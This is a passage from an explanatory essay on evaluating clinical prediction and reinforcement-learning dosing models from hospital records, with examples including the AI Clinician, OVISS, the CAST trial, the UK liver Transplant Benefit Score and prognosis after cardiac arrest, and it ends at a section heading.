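A randomised trial can estimate the difference a treatment makes because chance decides who gets it, so the two groups are alike on average. However, *From algorithms to action* explains that a trial estimates the average effect in a population, and that measuring the effect separately in every relevant subgroup would take too many patients to be feasible. Hospital records cover far more people, which is a large part of their appeal.

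In hospital records, however, doctors chose the treatment, usually for reasons that also affect the outcome. This is called confounding. In the following made-up records of 2,000 patients, doctors treated most of the severely ill and few of the mildly ill.

| | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 16 of 200 (8%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
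| Everyone | 336 of 1,000 (34%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The treatment helps both groups, yet treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated ones. Comparing patients of equal severity shows an average benefit of 6 percentage points, but this is possible only if someone recorded the severity. If a doctor treated a patient because he looked grey and clammy, and nobody wrote that down, no analysis can adjust for it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, warn that statistics alone cannot confirm that the data include every confounder. People who know the disease have to judge that.

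### A harmful model that looks accurate

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a prediction model can harm patients and still pass the usual accuracy check afterwards. In their example, a hospital wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. It keeps the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

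To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Treat everyone (the old policy) | Treat slow-growing tumours only (the model's policy) | Treat fast-growing tumours only |
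|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| All survivors | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| Model's discrimination | 65% | 75% | 65% |

Discrimination, on which Epic's sepsis model scored 63%, is how often a survivor gets a better score than a patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 65% to 75% because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model was working well, even though 20 more patients died.

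Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, separates predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Here the prediction does both. Of the 80 patients with fast-growing tumours who die untreated, about 60 would have died even with treatment, so the prediction changed the outcome only for the other 20 or so, and nobody can tell which patients belong to which group.

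Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual rates. It would reveal a change in this example, because the model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20% of those patients now survive. But a model that helped patients would lose its calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model stays calibrated after hospitals start using it only if it changes no treatment, or changes treatment only where treatment has no effect. Retraining the model on the new records would restore its calibration by lowering the prediction to 20%, which would make radiotherapy look even less worthwhile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would slow the loop, provided the hospital had recorded which decisions the model affected.

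A helpful model can also look as if it is failing. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. If doctors use a model to identify the high-risk group and give them a drug that halves their risk, 20 heart attacks are prevented. But the model's discrimination, which measures how well it separates patients who have heart attacks from those who don't, falls from 70% to 60%, and a hospital might withdraw the model as a result.

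The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and an old policy of treating everybody or nobody. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues still found harmful models whose discrimination rose by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to work with or without access to the model, then compares the outcomes of all patients in the two groups.

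### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a program meant to learn directly from records which treatment works best. The program was applied to two sepsis treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). Doctors disagree about how much of each to give. The program used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward.

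1. The team took 17,083 admissions from the intensive care units of one US teaching hospital and divided each into four-hour blocks, with 48 measurements per block.
2. An algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups, or "states", of similar patients.
3. The team sorted the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 possible combinations.
4. A patient who survived 90 days earned a reward of 100, and one who died earned −100.
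5. From how patients had moved between states, the program calculated which combination led to the highest expected reward in each state.

The team then tested the resulting policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended doses.

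#### How the team estimated the policy's value

No patient had received treatment from the AI Clinician, so the team estimated what would have happened with a method called weighted importance sampling. The method looks for past patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Each patient gets a weight *w*, found by multiplying together, for every four-hour block, the ratio

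(chance that the new policy gives this treatment) / (chance that doctors gave it)

If *R* is the patient's reward, the estimated value of the policy is

Σ*wR* / Σ*w*

When the new policy always picks a single treatment in each state, a patient's weight is zero if the doctor chose differently even once. Very few patients keep a nonzero weight. If doctors agreed with the policy in 70% of blocks, independently each time, the chance of agreement throughout a 13-block stay would be 0.7^13, or about 1%.

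#### What critics found

Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski and two of his co-authors, had already examined this problem in a sepsis policy of their own, trained on records from the same hospital. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had any weight in the estimate. Their stays averaged about 15 hours, against 52 hours for the whole group. One version of the method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both the learned policy and the doctors, because the only patients who matched that policy were those who had needed neither treatment. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that other sepsis research has found the same result.

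Gottesman and colleagues also undermined the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendation. They drew the same graph for their own policy and found the same pattern, with the lowest mortality where the doses agreed. The pattern also appeared for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and for vasopressors the three graphs were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality will seem lowest where doses match almost any policy that usually recommends small ones.

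These results do not come from the published AI Clinician, whose estimate may have been based on more patients. But Jeter and colleagues, another group of critics, pointed out that in the 2018 paper's analysis, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method had evaluated that policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

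The reply explains the odd result but does not make the estimate reliable. Among patients on vasopressors, those whose treatment matches a policy for their whole stay may still be the ones with short, uneventful illnesses. The team also said it had restricted the program to treatments that doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, at most 5% had, so there is little evidence about its effect there.

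Komorowski and colleagues never claimed that the system was ready for patients. They asked for prospective trials from the start, and in their reply they called the system "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses in a closed loop.

### Learned dosing in 2025 and 2026

Few such trials have followed. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026 on treatment policies learned from records. Only three tested their policy prospectively in people. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 used only past records.

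Frost and colleagues also found a problem with dividing records into equal blocks of time, as the AI Clinician did. If a nurse sees a high glucose reading at 1:10 and raises the insulin at 1:20, and both fall in the same block, the program matches the insulin change with the previous block's readings, and the high reading appears to result from the change. In real intensive care records, this reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of such pairs. They then trained dosing programs on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes. Programs trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from, yet the estimate from records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. The timing of decisions in the simulator was random, which may exaggerate the damage, but the comparison is valuable because a simulator can show how a policy actually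 performs.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent result on sepsis. The study examined when patients already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, should also start a second one, vasopressin. The team trained a rule on 3,608 patients and checked it on 10,217 others from 227 hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, whereas doctors had started it in 31%. When doctors acted as the rule recommended, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

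OVISS drew all its patients from past records, so the review *Transforming sepsis management* is wrong to call it a prospective study. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that confounding could affect the result. They adjusted for many measurements and looked for associations that should not exist, such as a link between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered block of time. Such checks can expose some kinds of bias, but they cannot rule out bias from an unrecorded reason for treating.

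*ABC'S of AI* calls for caution because the benefit estimated in OVISS is larger than randomised trials would suggest. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), while the OVISS estimate is an odds ratio of 0.81. These results are closer than they look, because an odds ratio makes a reduction in risk seem larger when deaths are common. At the 41% mortality in the three outside datasets, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.88, just inside the trials' confidence interval. The trials also mainly tested whether to use these drugs, rather than when to start them. OVISS could be right about timing, but its estimate does not establish that.

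A model can also score well on average on past records yet give poor advice in difficult cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used weighted importance sampling to test a different sepsis model on 6,928 past patients. The model scored better than the doctors overall, but its advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal signs in several organs and in those for whom reasonable treatments varied widely.

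The team then gave 228 critical care physicians written descriptions of complex cases, for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Working alone, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. The model's single recommendation was optimal 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, outperforming the model because they often adjusted poor advice. Their lead over unaided physicians could be due to chance. The experiment was prospective, but it used written cases and experts' ratings, so it does not show what happens to patients. The relevant figure for a system that acts alone is 31.8%, since nobody would adjust its choice.

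Dosing programs for other drugs have mostly stopped at the same stage. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) trained and tested its program on 47,144 past stays. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* also compared its program's insulin doses with senior clinicians' doses, but no patient's treatment depended on the program.

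At least one randomised trial has tested AI-guided dosing. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* assigned hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to doses set by a machine-learning program or by physicians. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that, over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the program and 73.6% with senior endocrinologists. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the program was not meaningfully worse.

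Insulin dosing is easier to test than sepsis treatment because glucose responds within hours, so researchers can judge each dose, whereas whether a patient survives sepsis is known only after many treatment decisions. But the trial measured glucose, which matters to patients mainly because of its effect on their health.

### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly an intermediate measure can mislead. Some patients have frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers after a heart attack. Researchers expected suppressing these beats to prevent sudden death, and several drugs suppressed them well.

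CAST began enrolling patients in 1987. Before randomising anybody, doctors tried the drugs openly on each patient. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, they wanted patients in whom at least one drug suppressed the abnormal rhythm by 80% to 90%. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they received either a drug that had suppressed their abnormal rhythm or a placebo.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch reports a final count, after an average of 10 months, of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. Veeva's *Cardiac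 Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* records that the part of the trial testing the third drug, moricizine, also stopped early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

Each of these patients had already responded to the drug, by the measure doctors were using. A closed-loop system that gave flecainide and counted extra heartbeats would have recorded a success in nearly all of them. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen about one extra death in 10 months. That would not have seemed unusual after a heart attack, so a comparison group was needed to show that the drugs were killing people.

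Learned dosing policies carry the same risk when their reward includes intermediate measures. The reward in OVISS combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) and the dose of norepinephrine. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so starting it could increase the reward even if no more patients survived. Komorowski and colleagues avoided this by rewarding only survival, citing evidence that treating sepsis to improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival. However, a single reward at the end of a stay makes it hard to tell which decision mattered.

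### When records can show a treatment effect

Records are still useful despite these problems, because trials are slow and expensive, and for some questions nobody will ever run one. Gottesman et al. compare ignoring records to telling a doctor not to learn from colleagues.

The most disciplined way to use records is target-trial emulation. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who may enter, which treatments they will compare, when follow-up starts and which outcome counts. They then follow it as closely as the records allow. This prevents some serious mistakes. For example, a patient who starts vasopressin five hours after going into shock must have survived those five hours, so comparing patients who ever received the drug with those who never did will make the drug look better than it is. A protocol that assigns every patient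 to a strategy from the same starting point avoids this bias.

Even a careful emulation depends on three assumptions.

- The records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In the notation above, once researchers know *X*, the doctor's choice tells them nothing more about *Y*₀ or *Y*₁.
- Patients of every kind had a real chance of receiving each treatment. The AI Clinician's recommendations were weak on this point in the 237 states where few or no patients had received them.
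- The treatment in the records is the one that the system would give. A four-hour total of fluid could describe a rapid infusion or a slow drip, and these may affect a patient differently.

Researchers can check the second assumption by counting patients, and the third by examining how staff recorded doses. The first is the hardest to check because the data cannot confirm it. It is most believable when doctors followed a written rule based on recorded measurements, such as a dose set by a blood test, and least believable when they relied on how the patient looked or on a conversation with the family. Researchers can also test the method on a question that a trial has already answered. If the method gets the answer wrong, it should not guide a dose, but getting it right once doesn't guarantee that its next result will be correct.

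Records can also help researchers choose which trial to run. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors, expressed as norepinephrine, reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Hospitals later switch to the other threshold. Both thresholds fall within current practice. The OVISS rule started the drug at a median of 0.20 and doctors at 0.37, so the trial tests much the same idea, that starting earlier is better. If the lower threshold saves lives, hospitals will have good reason to start vasopressin sooner. A further trial would have to compare the learned rule with that simple threshold to justify letting the rule decide.

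## Deciding on an irreversible treatment when its benefit is only predicted

Even a sound estimate of a treatment's effect leaves the result for any one patient uncertain. A doctor can stop a vasopressin drip if it does not help, but removing an organ is irreversible, meaning nobody can undo its main effect on the patient. A surgeon therefore has to ask whether she could learn more before she operates.

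### What waiting is worth

Suppose that an operation has a 60% chance of a gain of 10 and a 40% chance of a loss of 8, compared with not operating. The units might be months of good health, though how bad a loss is depends on the patient's own values. Operating now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

That is better than never operating. But suppose a scan next month would show whether this patient would gain or lose. The surgeon could then operate only if the patient would gain. If the month's delay costs *c*, in pain or worsening disease, waiting is worth

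0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − *c* = 6 − *c*

The scan avoids an expected loss of 3.2 (40% of 8), so waiting is better while *c* is below 3.2, even though operating today has a positive expected value.

The advantage of waiting comes from irreversibility. If a surgeon could easily undo a bad result, so that the patient lost 1 instead of 8, operating now would be worth 5.6. Waiting would then be better only if the harm from the delay were less than 0.4.

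Quasi-option value is the value of what someone learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is something to learn. Economists developed the idea for land, where a developer who builds on a wilderness cannot restore it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, credits it to Claude Henry's work of 1974 and to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

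The last condition often does not hold in medicine. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built on the land. Watching a tumour for a month may show how fast it grows, but not how it would respond to a drug. When only treatment can provide the information, a small, reversible step is sometimes better than waiting. For example, before deciding to destroy a nerve, a doctor can numb it with local anaesthetic for a few hours to see whether the pain stops.

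### When acting now becomes the better choice

Real tests make mistakes. If the scan gives the right answer with probability *a*, whichever way the operation would turn out, waiting is worth

0.6 × *a* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *a*) × 8 − *c*

The table shows how quickly the case for waiting weakens as the scan becomes less accurate.

| Accuracy of the scan | Value of waiting, before its cost | Highest cost at which waiting is better |
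|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 65% | 2.8 | None |

The operation breaks even when the chance of a gain is 44%. If the scan is right only 65% of the time, a patient with a bad result still has a chance slightly above 44%, so the surgeon would operate whatever the scan showed, and waiting for the result has no value. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) gives the general rule that the value of keeping an option open cannot exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. He adds that some of his conclusions need modifying when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much tissue to remove.

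A higher predicted chance of benefit also weakens the case for waiting. If that chance were 90%, operating now would be worth 8.2, and even a perfect scan would justify a delay only if the harm from waiting were less than 0.8.

But the prediction may be wrong. If the software predicts a 60% chance of a gain and the true chance is 40%, operating at once loses 0.8 on average, while waiting for a perfect scan is still worth 4 − *c*. A test that does not depend on the software protects patients from the software's errors as well as from bad luck. This protection matters most when the prediction comes from past records.

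### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

A liver transplant is irreversible for more than the recipient, because giving a donated liver to one patient denies it to the others on the list, some of whom may die waiting. The liver can't be stored for long, so someone has to choose between patients on predictions alone.

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has made many of these choices with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. The formula uses ordinary survival statistics, but it raises the same problem as a learned model. It ranks most adults who need a liver because of long-term liver disease or liver cancer, but only for livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. The most urgent patients have priority and are not ranked by the score.

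NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes the steps.

1. The program finds patients on this list whose blood group is suitable and whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's.
2. It predicts how long each would survive without a transplant and how long with this particular liver, using 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor.
3. It subtracts the first prediction from the second.
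4. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer.
5. The transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. It may decline, but it cannot accept the liver for a different patient.

The surgeon therefore decides whether to operate but not whom to treat. She has to weigh the risks of this liver against the risks of waiting for another, as in the calculation above, but here a patient's life is at stake. Surgeons often wait. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, patients who received a named offer had a median of two offers, and one patient had 34.

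Subtracting one survival prediction from the other is the right kind of calculation for a treatment effect, and the UK chose it deliberately. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the UK could instead have given livers to the sickest patients, as most countries do, or to those likely to live longest after a transplant. The difference between the two predictions combines these aims. The Trust adds that this combined aim is the hardest to check, because it depends on both predictions.

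#### What a five-year limit does

The score counts only the next five years, or about 1,826 days. The made-up patients below show why that matters.

| | Survival without a transplant | Survival with one | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 3 years | 30 years | 27 years | 2 years |
| Patient aged 65 | 1 year | 12 years | 11 years | 4 years |

The younger patient gains far more life but gets the lower score. Most transplant patients survive the five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is close to the maximum for nearly everyone. The ranking then depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without one, and the models predict earlier death for older people.

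The effect is large. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) quotes a modelling study that applied the score to 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, using synthetic data for some inputs. The table gives the median predictions.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Days of survival with one | 1,599 | 1,573 |
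| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Older and younger patients had equally severe disease according to standard blood-based scores. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even when they were too well to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients had to become dangerously ill before they scored that high.

Older patients may in fact die sooner without a transplant, but the data are thin. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, explains that few patients are still waiting after two years because most have had a transplant, died or left the list. The survival curve also changed greatly depending on which registration year the statisticians used as the baseline, and they eventually replaced it with a simulated curve that drew on other registries and known data. Five-year survival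 without a transplant, one of the two figures subtracted to predict benefit, is therefore partly an informed guess.

A longer horizon would not have fixed this, because it would have rested on even less data. It would also have favoured the young, and nobody can decide from a survival model whether it is fair for a health service to do that. Yet choosing five years meant deciding against favouring them, and few patients knew that anyone had made that choice.

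#### What critics found, and the reply

In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues published a warning in the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. That November, the *Financial Times* published an investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. According to AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, she learned of the score by accident, and her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it. She had no way to appeal, and when she asked the health service to explain the score, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand.

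A BBC report quoted by the blog Super Punch (2024) found that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average for a liver than those over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions because livers are scarce, and that the system is saving lives.

Any scheme that gives priority to people who will die soonest makes others wait longer, so the waiting times do not prove that the score is wrong. But the score does not measure what the wait is like. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. Some of its members describe their time on the list as "years lost".

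AI Snake Oil accepts that follow-up studies found the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced, but the longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Survival in the year after a transplant did not change significantly. The period includes the pandemic, when several centres closed temporarily, so a simple comparison with earlier years could hide a benefit or exaggerate one. Overall death rates also cannot show whether the right patients received the livers.

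#### What has changed

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022. Seven months later it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital in the score for patients without cancer. It has also given priority, outside the score, to people with long-term liver disease whose organs suddenly fail.

A formal review went further. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025, the review's draft report recommended a need-based score that includes quality of life, an appeals process, and a calculator that shows patients their score. It also advised against using age unadjusted. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by the score and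 includes age.

PSC Support was most concerned about the delay, because changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made to the system. A health service can change its formula, but each month of delay adds more transplants that nobody can reverse. In the meantime, livers from donors whose hearts had stopped went to transplant centres, where doctors could choose the recipient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members, because it let doctors partly make up for the score.

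### Predictions used to withdraw life support

Organisers of liver transplants can see what happens to the patients they choose. A prediction of poor recovery after a cardiac arrest is harder to check because it can be self-fulfilling. Many patients whose hearts restart remain unconscious because their brains went without oxygen. If doctors expect no meaningful recovery, they may withdraw the ventilator and other support. The patient then nearly always dies, so the prediction looks correct even if it was wrong.

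Suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients, 10 of whom would have recovered with continued care. If doctors withdraw support from 90 of the 100 without knowing which ones would recover, they will on average withdraw it from nine of those 10. Only one patient then recovers, so the records show one wrong prediction when there were actually 10.

*Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis with mortality after cardiac arrest* (Elmer, Torres and colleagues, 2016) estimates how many deaths early withdrawal causes. In about a third of the North American patients who died in hospital, doctors had withdrawn support within 72 hours because they expected a poor neurological outcome. Using the outcomes of similar patients whose care continued, the team calculated that 26% of these patients would have survived and 16% would have recovered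 good function. The estimate comes from records, so it could be too high if doctors saw bad signs they didn't record. Even if the true figure were half as large, early withdrawal would still be causing the deaths of some patients who could have gone home.

Whether life support is withdrawn after a severe head injury may depend on the hospital. *Mortality associated with withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for patients with severe traumatic brain injury* (Turgeon, Lauzier and colleagues, 2011) reports on 720 patients at six Canadian trauma centres. About 70% of the deaths followed a withdrawal of life support, but the share ranged from 45% at one centre to 87% at another. Differences in patients or in families' wishes could explain some of the gap, but it seems unlikely that doctors at all six centres were making the same predictions with the same accuracy.

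#### Why guidelines require delay and several tests

The European Resuscitation Council and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, in their joint guidelines of 2021, tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before they conclude that the outcome is likely to be poor. They must first rule out other explanations for the coma, particularly sedative drugs, which can linger after cooling treatment. If the patient still makes no useful movement in response to pain, the guidelines ask for at least two bad signs from this list:

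- no pupil or corneal reflexes
- no response in the brain's outer layer when doctors stimulate a nerve in each wrist
- a severely abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity
- a high blood level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release
- persistent muscle jerks in the first three days
- widespread damage on a brain scan.

With fewer than two, doctors continue care and examine the patient again later.

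Different kinds of evidence help because they fail for different reasons. Suppose two tests each wrongly predict a poor outcome in 5% of patients who would recover. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of these patients. But if the same sedative causes both errors, the figure could be as high as 5%. Sedatives can affect both a bedside examination and an electrical recording, but they do not make a brain scan show damage. Likewise, two programs that read the same scan should count as one kind of evidence, however different their designs.

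The delay usually does less harm than the mistake it prevents. But it adds days of intensive care, and a patient who starts to breathe unaided in that time may survive in a condition she would have refused. Her known wishes, but not the confidence level of a computer's prediction, can therefore justify stopping treatment sooner.

A program trained on ordinary hospital records will partly learn to predict when doctors withdrew life support. Developers need to test it on patients whose care continued regardless of the prediction, for instance in Italy or South Korea, where doctors have rarely withdrawn life support after a cardiac arrest. Until they do, its output should not count as one of the two signs. Software should never carry out the withdrawal itself.

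### Objections to caution

#### Delay can also be irreversible

This objection is serious because waiting for more information can be fatal, for example when people with long-term liver disease have sudden organ failure. The British Liver Trust reports that 70% of these patients, often young adults, used to die within 28 days. Doctors rarely considered a transplant, and patients often became too ill for one or died before a liver arrived.

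To include this risk in the calculation, let *d* be the chance that a patient who would have gained from the operation loses the opportunity during the wait. With a perfect test and no other drawbacks to waiting, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − *d*), so it is better than operating now if *d* is below 53%. With the 80% accurate test, the limit falls to 28%.

If the daily risk of death were constant, 70% mortality at 28 days would mean about 12% at three days and 45% at two weeks. With the gains and losses in the example, which are not estimates for transplants, a surgeon should wait three days for the 80% accurate test but not two weeks. The objection is therefore right that caution does not always mean delay. But in many planned operations, waiting a few weeks does the patient very little harm, so the objection does not show that acting at once is the default.

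#### All medicine acts on predictions

A surgeon who removes a gallbladder is predicting that the patient will be better off without it. Surgeons would never operate if they had to be certain, and nobody asks them to prove that each patient will benefit.

The calculation does not require certainty either. It still favors operating when the chance of harm is 40% and there is no way to learn more. But a mistake in software can spread further than a surgeon's. A surgeon with a mistaken belief harms her own patients, and her colleagues at other hospitals may disagree with her. If a formula ranks all of a country's liver patients, the same error applies to every one of them, and no hospital is using a different method for comparison. A surgeon can also change her mind if she opens the abdomen and finds something unexpected, whereas a program can use only the inputs its makers chose for it.

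These are reasons to want more evidence before software chooses irreversible treatments for many patients, but they don't show that a surgeon's prediction is better in any single case. A surgeon takes the same risk if she operates without being able to say what result would make her hold back.

#### Trials also predict for the next patient

Critics of randomised trials often point out that applying a trial's result to anyone outside the trial is also a prediction. An average benefit can include many patients who were harmed. The figures for the imaginary operation could have come from a perfect trial in which 60% of patients gained and 40% lost. That trial would justify the estimate of 2.8 but would not show which group the next patient belongs to.

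This objection is a good reason not to rely on a positive trial alone. If a cheap test can identify the patients whom an operation would leave worse off, a surgeon should use it even after a large trial. But a prediction from a trial still requires fewer assumptions than one from patient records. Applying a trial's result requires the next patient to resemble those who took part, which a doctor can partly check. An estimate from records requires this too, and also that no confounder went unrecorded, which is harder to check. That extra assumption may be acceptable for an action that a later doctor could reverse, but doctors should accept it for removing an organ only in an emergency.

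### When a predicted benefit is enough

A predicted benefit can justify an irreversible treatment if all of these are true:

1. The prediction compares outcomes with and without the treatment. A high risk of death is not enough.
2. The evidence for that difference comes from a randomised trial in similar patients. In an emergency that no trial has covered, careful analysis of records may have to do.
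3. The outcome and the time horizon match what matters to the patient. A five-year limit would fail this condition for most 30-year-olds.
4. The benefit remains if the prediction is wrong by a plausible amount. In the example, the operation stops being worthwhile when the chance of a gain falls from 60% to below 44%, so a model that could easily be out by 20 points would fail.
5. No available test, smaller step or reversible treatment could change the decision at an acceptable cost in delay.

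If the fifth condition fails, the team should take the test or the smaller step first. If any other condition fails, the prediction can still be a reason to examine the patient, but it should not be the reason to operate.

The team also needs to write a record before anyone acts. It should state the predicted outcome with and without treatment, the range of uncertainty, what the team considered waiting for, and why it did not wait. The patient needs a way to see and challenge the prediction, which Meredith did not have. Someone has to follow up the people who did not receive the treatment. If a hospital tracks only the patients it operated on, it will find out when an operation went badly but not when it turned away a patient who would have benefited.

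In an emergency there may be time to record only a few words, such as "bleeding, no scan available, death likely within the hour". That is enough to explain why the surgeon could not wait, and the team can complete the record afterwards. When an operation is planned weeks ahead, the surgeon has time to write down the prediction and look for a test that might change it, so lack of time is no excuse for skipping either step.

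## Obtaining independent review before use

Before a system acts on patients, people outside the project need to examine the case for it, and they must be free to reject it. A team that writes down why it expects a treatment to help, or a company that tests its own robot, has checked only its own work. Different bodies review different parts of the case. A regulator judges the device, while a hospital judges whether its own staff can use it safely on its own patients.

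### What makes a review independent

Reviewers must have no stake in approval. A surgeon who helped design a robot, or who has built her clinic around it, can explain it to a committee but should not vote on it. Some people also have a stake in refusal. The anaesthetists who opposed the SEDASYS sedation machine stood to lose work, so the FDA needed its own reasons for rejecting it.

Reviewers also need the raw data, because a summary contains only what its writer chose to include. For example, the average error of the bone-cutting robot ArthroCut could hide a bad cut that the individual measurements would reveal. For a surgical robot, the raw data are the video and logs of every attempt, including abandoned ones, and the software version used each time.

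The pass mark has to be set before the results are known. Suppose a hospital tests a robot on 50 phantoms and the robot places the clip correctly in 46. If nobody has set a standard, people who want the robot will find reasons why 92% is good enough, and they will probably believe them.

Decision-makers can easily overrule a reviewer who can only advise. FDA could refuse SEDASYS after its expert panel had backed the machine because the panel's role is only advisory. A hospital committee with formal power to refuse a robot can lose that power in practice if it meets after the hospital has paid for the robot. The committee should meet before anyone signs the contract.

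### A safety case for a robot that places clips

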